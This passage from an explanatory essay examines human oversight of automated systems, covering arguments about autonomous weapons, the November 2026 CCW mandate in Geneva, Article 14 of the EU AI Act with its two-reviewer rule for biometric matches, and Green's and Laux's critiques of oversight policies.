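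The argument from dignity is that a machine cannot understand what it means to end a life, so being killed by its decision wrongs the victim even if a soldier would have fired too. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, made a version of this argument in a 2013 report. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for technology that reduces human value. One difficulty is that an artillery crew doesn't consider its victims one by one either. Supporters can answer that the crew at least decided to attack the people in that place, but this answer would also allow some autonomous weapons that a commander releases over a small area for a few minutes.

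These arguments call for different kinds of human involvement.

| Argument | Who would have to be involved |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | Someone who understood the risk and could have prevented the attack |
| Law | Someone who can judge the circumstances close enough to the time of the attack |
| Dignity | Someone who considers whether to kill these particular people |

A commander who approves a mission in the morning might satisfy the first row but not the third. A treaty that called only for "human control" would not specify which of these it required.

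### The Geneva decision of November 2026

States have discussed rules on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries declared in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 supported that view a year later. In September 2026 all 128 states agreed on a non-binding text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

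A review conference in Geneva then considered the draft, and on 21 November 2026 it gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is finished. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it.

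Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have to write an instrument rather than just elements of one, but the states that blocked a binding mandate in 2026 can block a binding protocol in 2028 under the same consensus rule. For now, the new mandate does not require any state to put a person in control of any weapon.

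### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further for civilian AI. Its AI Act of 2024, which exempts systems used only for military purposes, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help diagnose disease. Article 14, as adopted, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. This is close to the American approach to weapons, but it is binding law that outside authorities can enforce.

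The article also lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

This law is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name, but awareness of the bias may not help much. The programmers who reviewed an agent's Python code missed most of the hidden defects despite a written warning. The law lists what an overseer can do, but sets no minimum for how many of the system's errors she has to catch.

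Article 14 also has one fixed requirement for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two checks disproportionate, although a false match in these areas can do a great deal of harm.

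How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer accepts 20% of false matches and rejects 10% of true ones.

| Who must confirm the match | False matches accepted | True matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Two reviewers with independent errors | 4% | 19% |
| Two reviewers who make the same errors | 20% | 10% |

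The word "separately" in the law suggests the middle row. But both reviewers look at the same two faces, which the same software chose because they look alike, so the real figures probably lie between the last two rows. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the rule nearly doubles the share of true matches they reject. That trade-off is reasonable if a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, but poor if it only means a second look at a ticket.

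The Act's duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as hiring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities must make the systems they use comply by 2 August 2030.

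The same regulation lets the European Commission limit some of these requirements, including those on oversight, where the safety law covering a product gives at least equal protection. The regulation also softened a separate duty on staff training, so companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Green's objection to oversight duties

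A duty to provide oversight helps only if people can carry it out. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that they mostly assume, without evidence, that people can. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and others require the human contribution to be meaningful. Green argues that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he adds that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

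His second, more original claim is that ineffective oversight does harm of its own, because it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that caseworkers wrongly decide 8% of benefit claims and a new algorithm would wrongly decide 10%. An agency would normally reject the algorithm. But if it assumes that a human overseer will correct half of the errors, it expects an error rate of 5% and buys the system. If the overseer corrects only a tenth, the rate is 9%, which is worse than the caseworkers' 8%. The oversight requirement has then led to more errors than having no requirement, and the agency and the vendor can both blame the overseer.

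Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Directive 3000.09 already contains something like the first step, since reviewers must verify before a weapon is fielded that its design and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgement, but it has nothing like the public review and approval.

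Green's first claim, that people can't oversee algorithms, may be too general. Radiologists in the MASAI trial worked well with AI, and players of the wildfire game did slightly better than the AI alone. Both results still support his proposal, because researchers measured them before anyone had to rely on them.

Others would repair human oversight instead of moving it to institutions that approve algorithms in advance. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux agrees that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. He proposes rules that treat them with the distrust that democracies apply to officials, such as requiring them to justify their decisions and limiting how long they serve. These rules would help with careless or biased overseers, but less with conscientious ones who have only 30 seconds per case.

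Green's test also has practical limits. A trial before adoption measures overseers while they are alert and the system is new, but complacency and loss of skill develop later, so an agency would have to repeat the test. Few small agencies could afford a study large enough to detect rare errors. An agency might also hold the algorithm to a higher standard than the officials it would replace, whose own error rate may be unknown. Testing both on the same sample of past cases would address this and cost less than a full trial.

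The proposal still seems better than the usual practice. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government. Agencies are least likely to test default rules.

### Whether a person helps and whether a person should decide

These debates often treat two questions as one. The first is whether involving a person improves the results, which experiments can answer for a particular system, task and operator. The second is whether a person should decide even if the results are no better. Experiments can't settle the second question, but they can show what would be lost by requiring a person to decide.

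Suppose software wrongly rejects 4% of asylum claims and officials wrongly reject 5%. Over 10,000 claims, keeping the officials means 100 more wrong rejections. Two people who accept these figures could still disagree about whether to keep the officials. One could favour keeping them because an applicant is owed a hearing by a person who can understand her account and answer for the decision. The other could reply that the 100 additional people wrongly rejected would have preferred a correct decision.

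The experiments still matter to the second question, because the reasons for keeping a person assume that she really decides. An official who approves every recommendation unread produces the same 4% as the software, but she has not heard anyone's account and can hardly answer for the outcome. The same is true of an operator who has two seconds to veto a strike. Anyone who wants a person to make the decision, for reasons of responsibility or dignity, therefore has to give her the time, information and authority to refuse, and check now and then whether she ever refuses.
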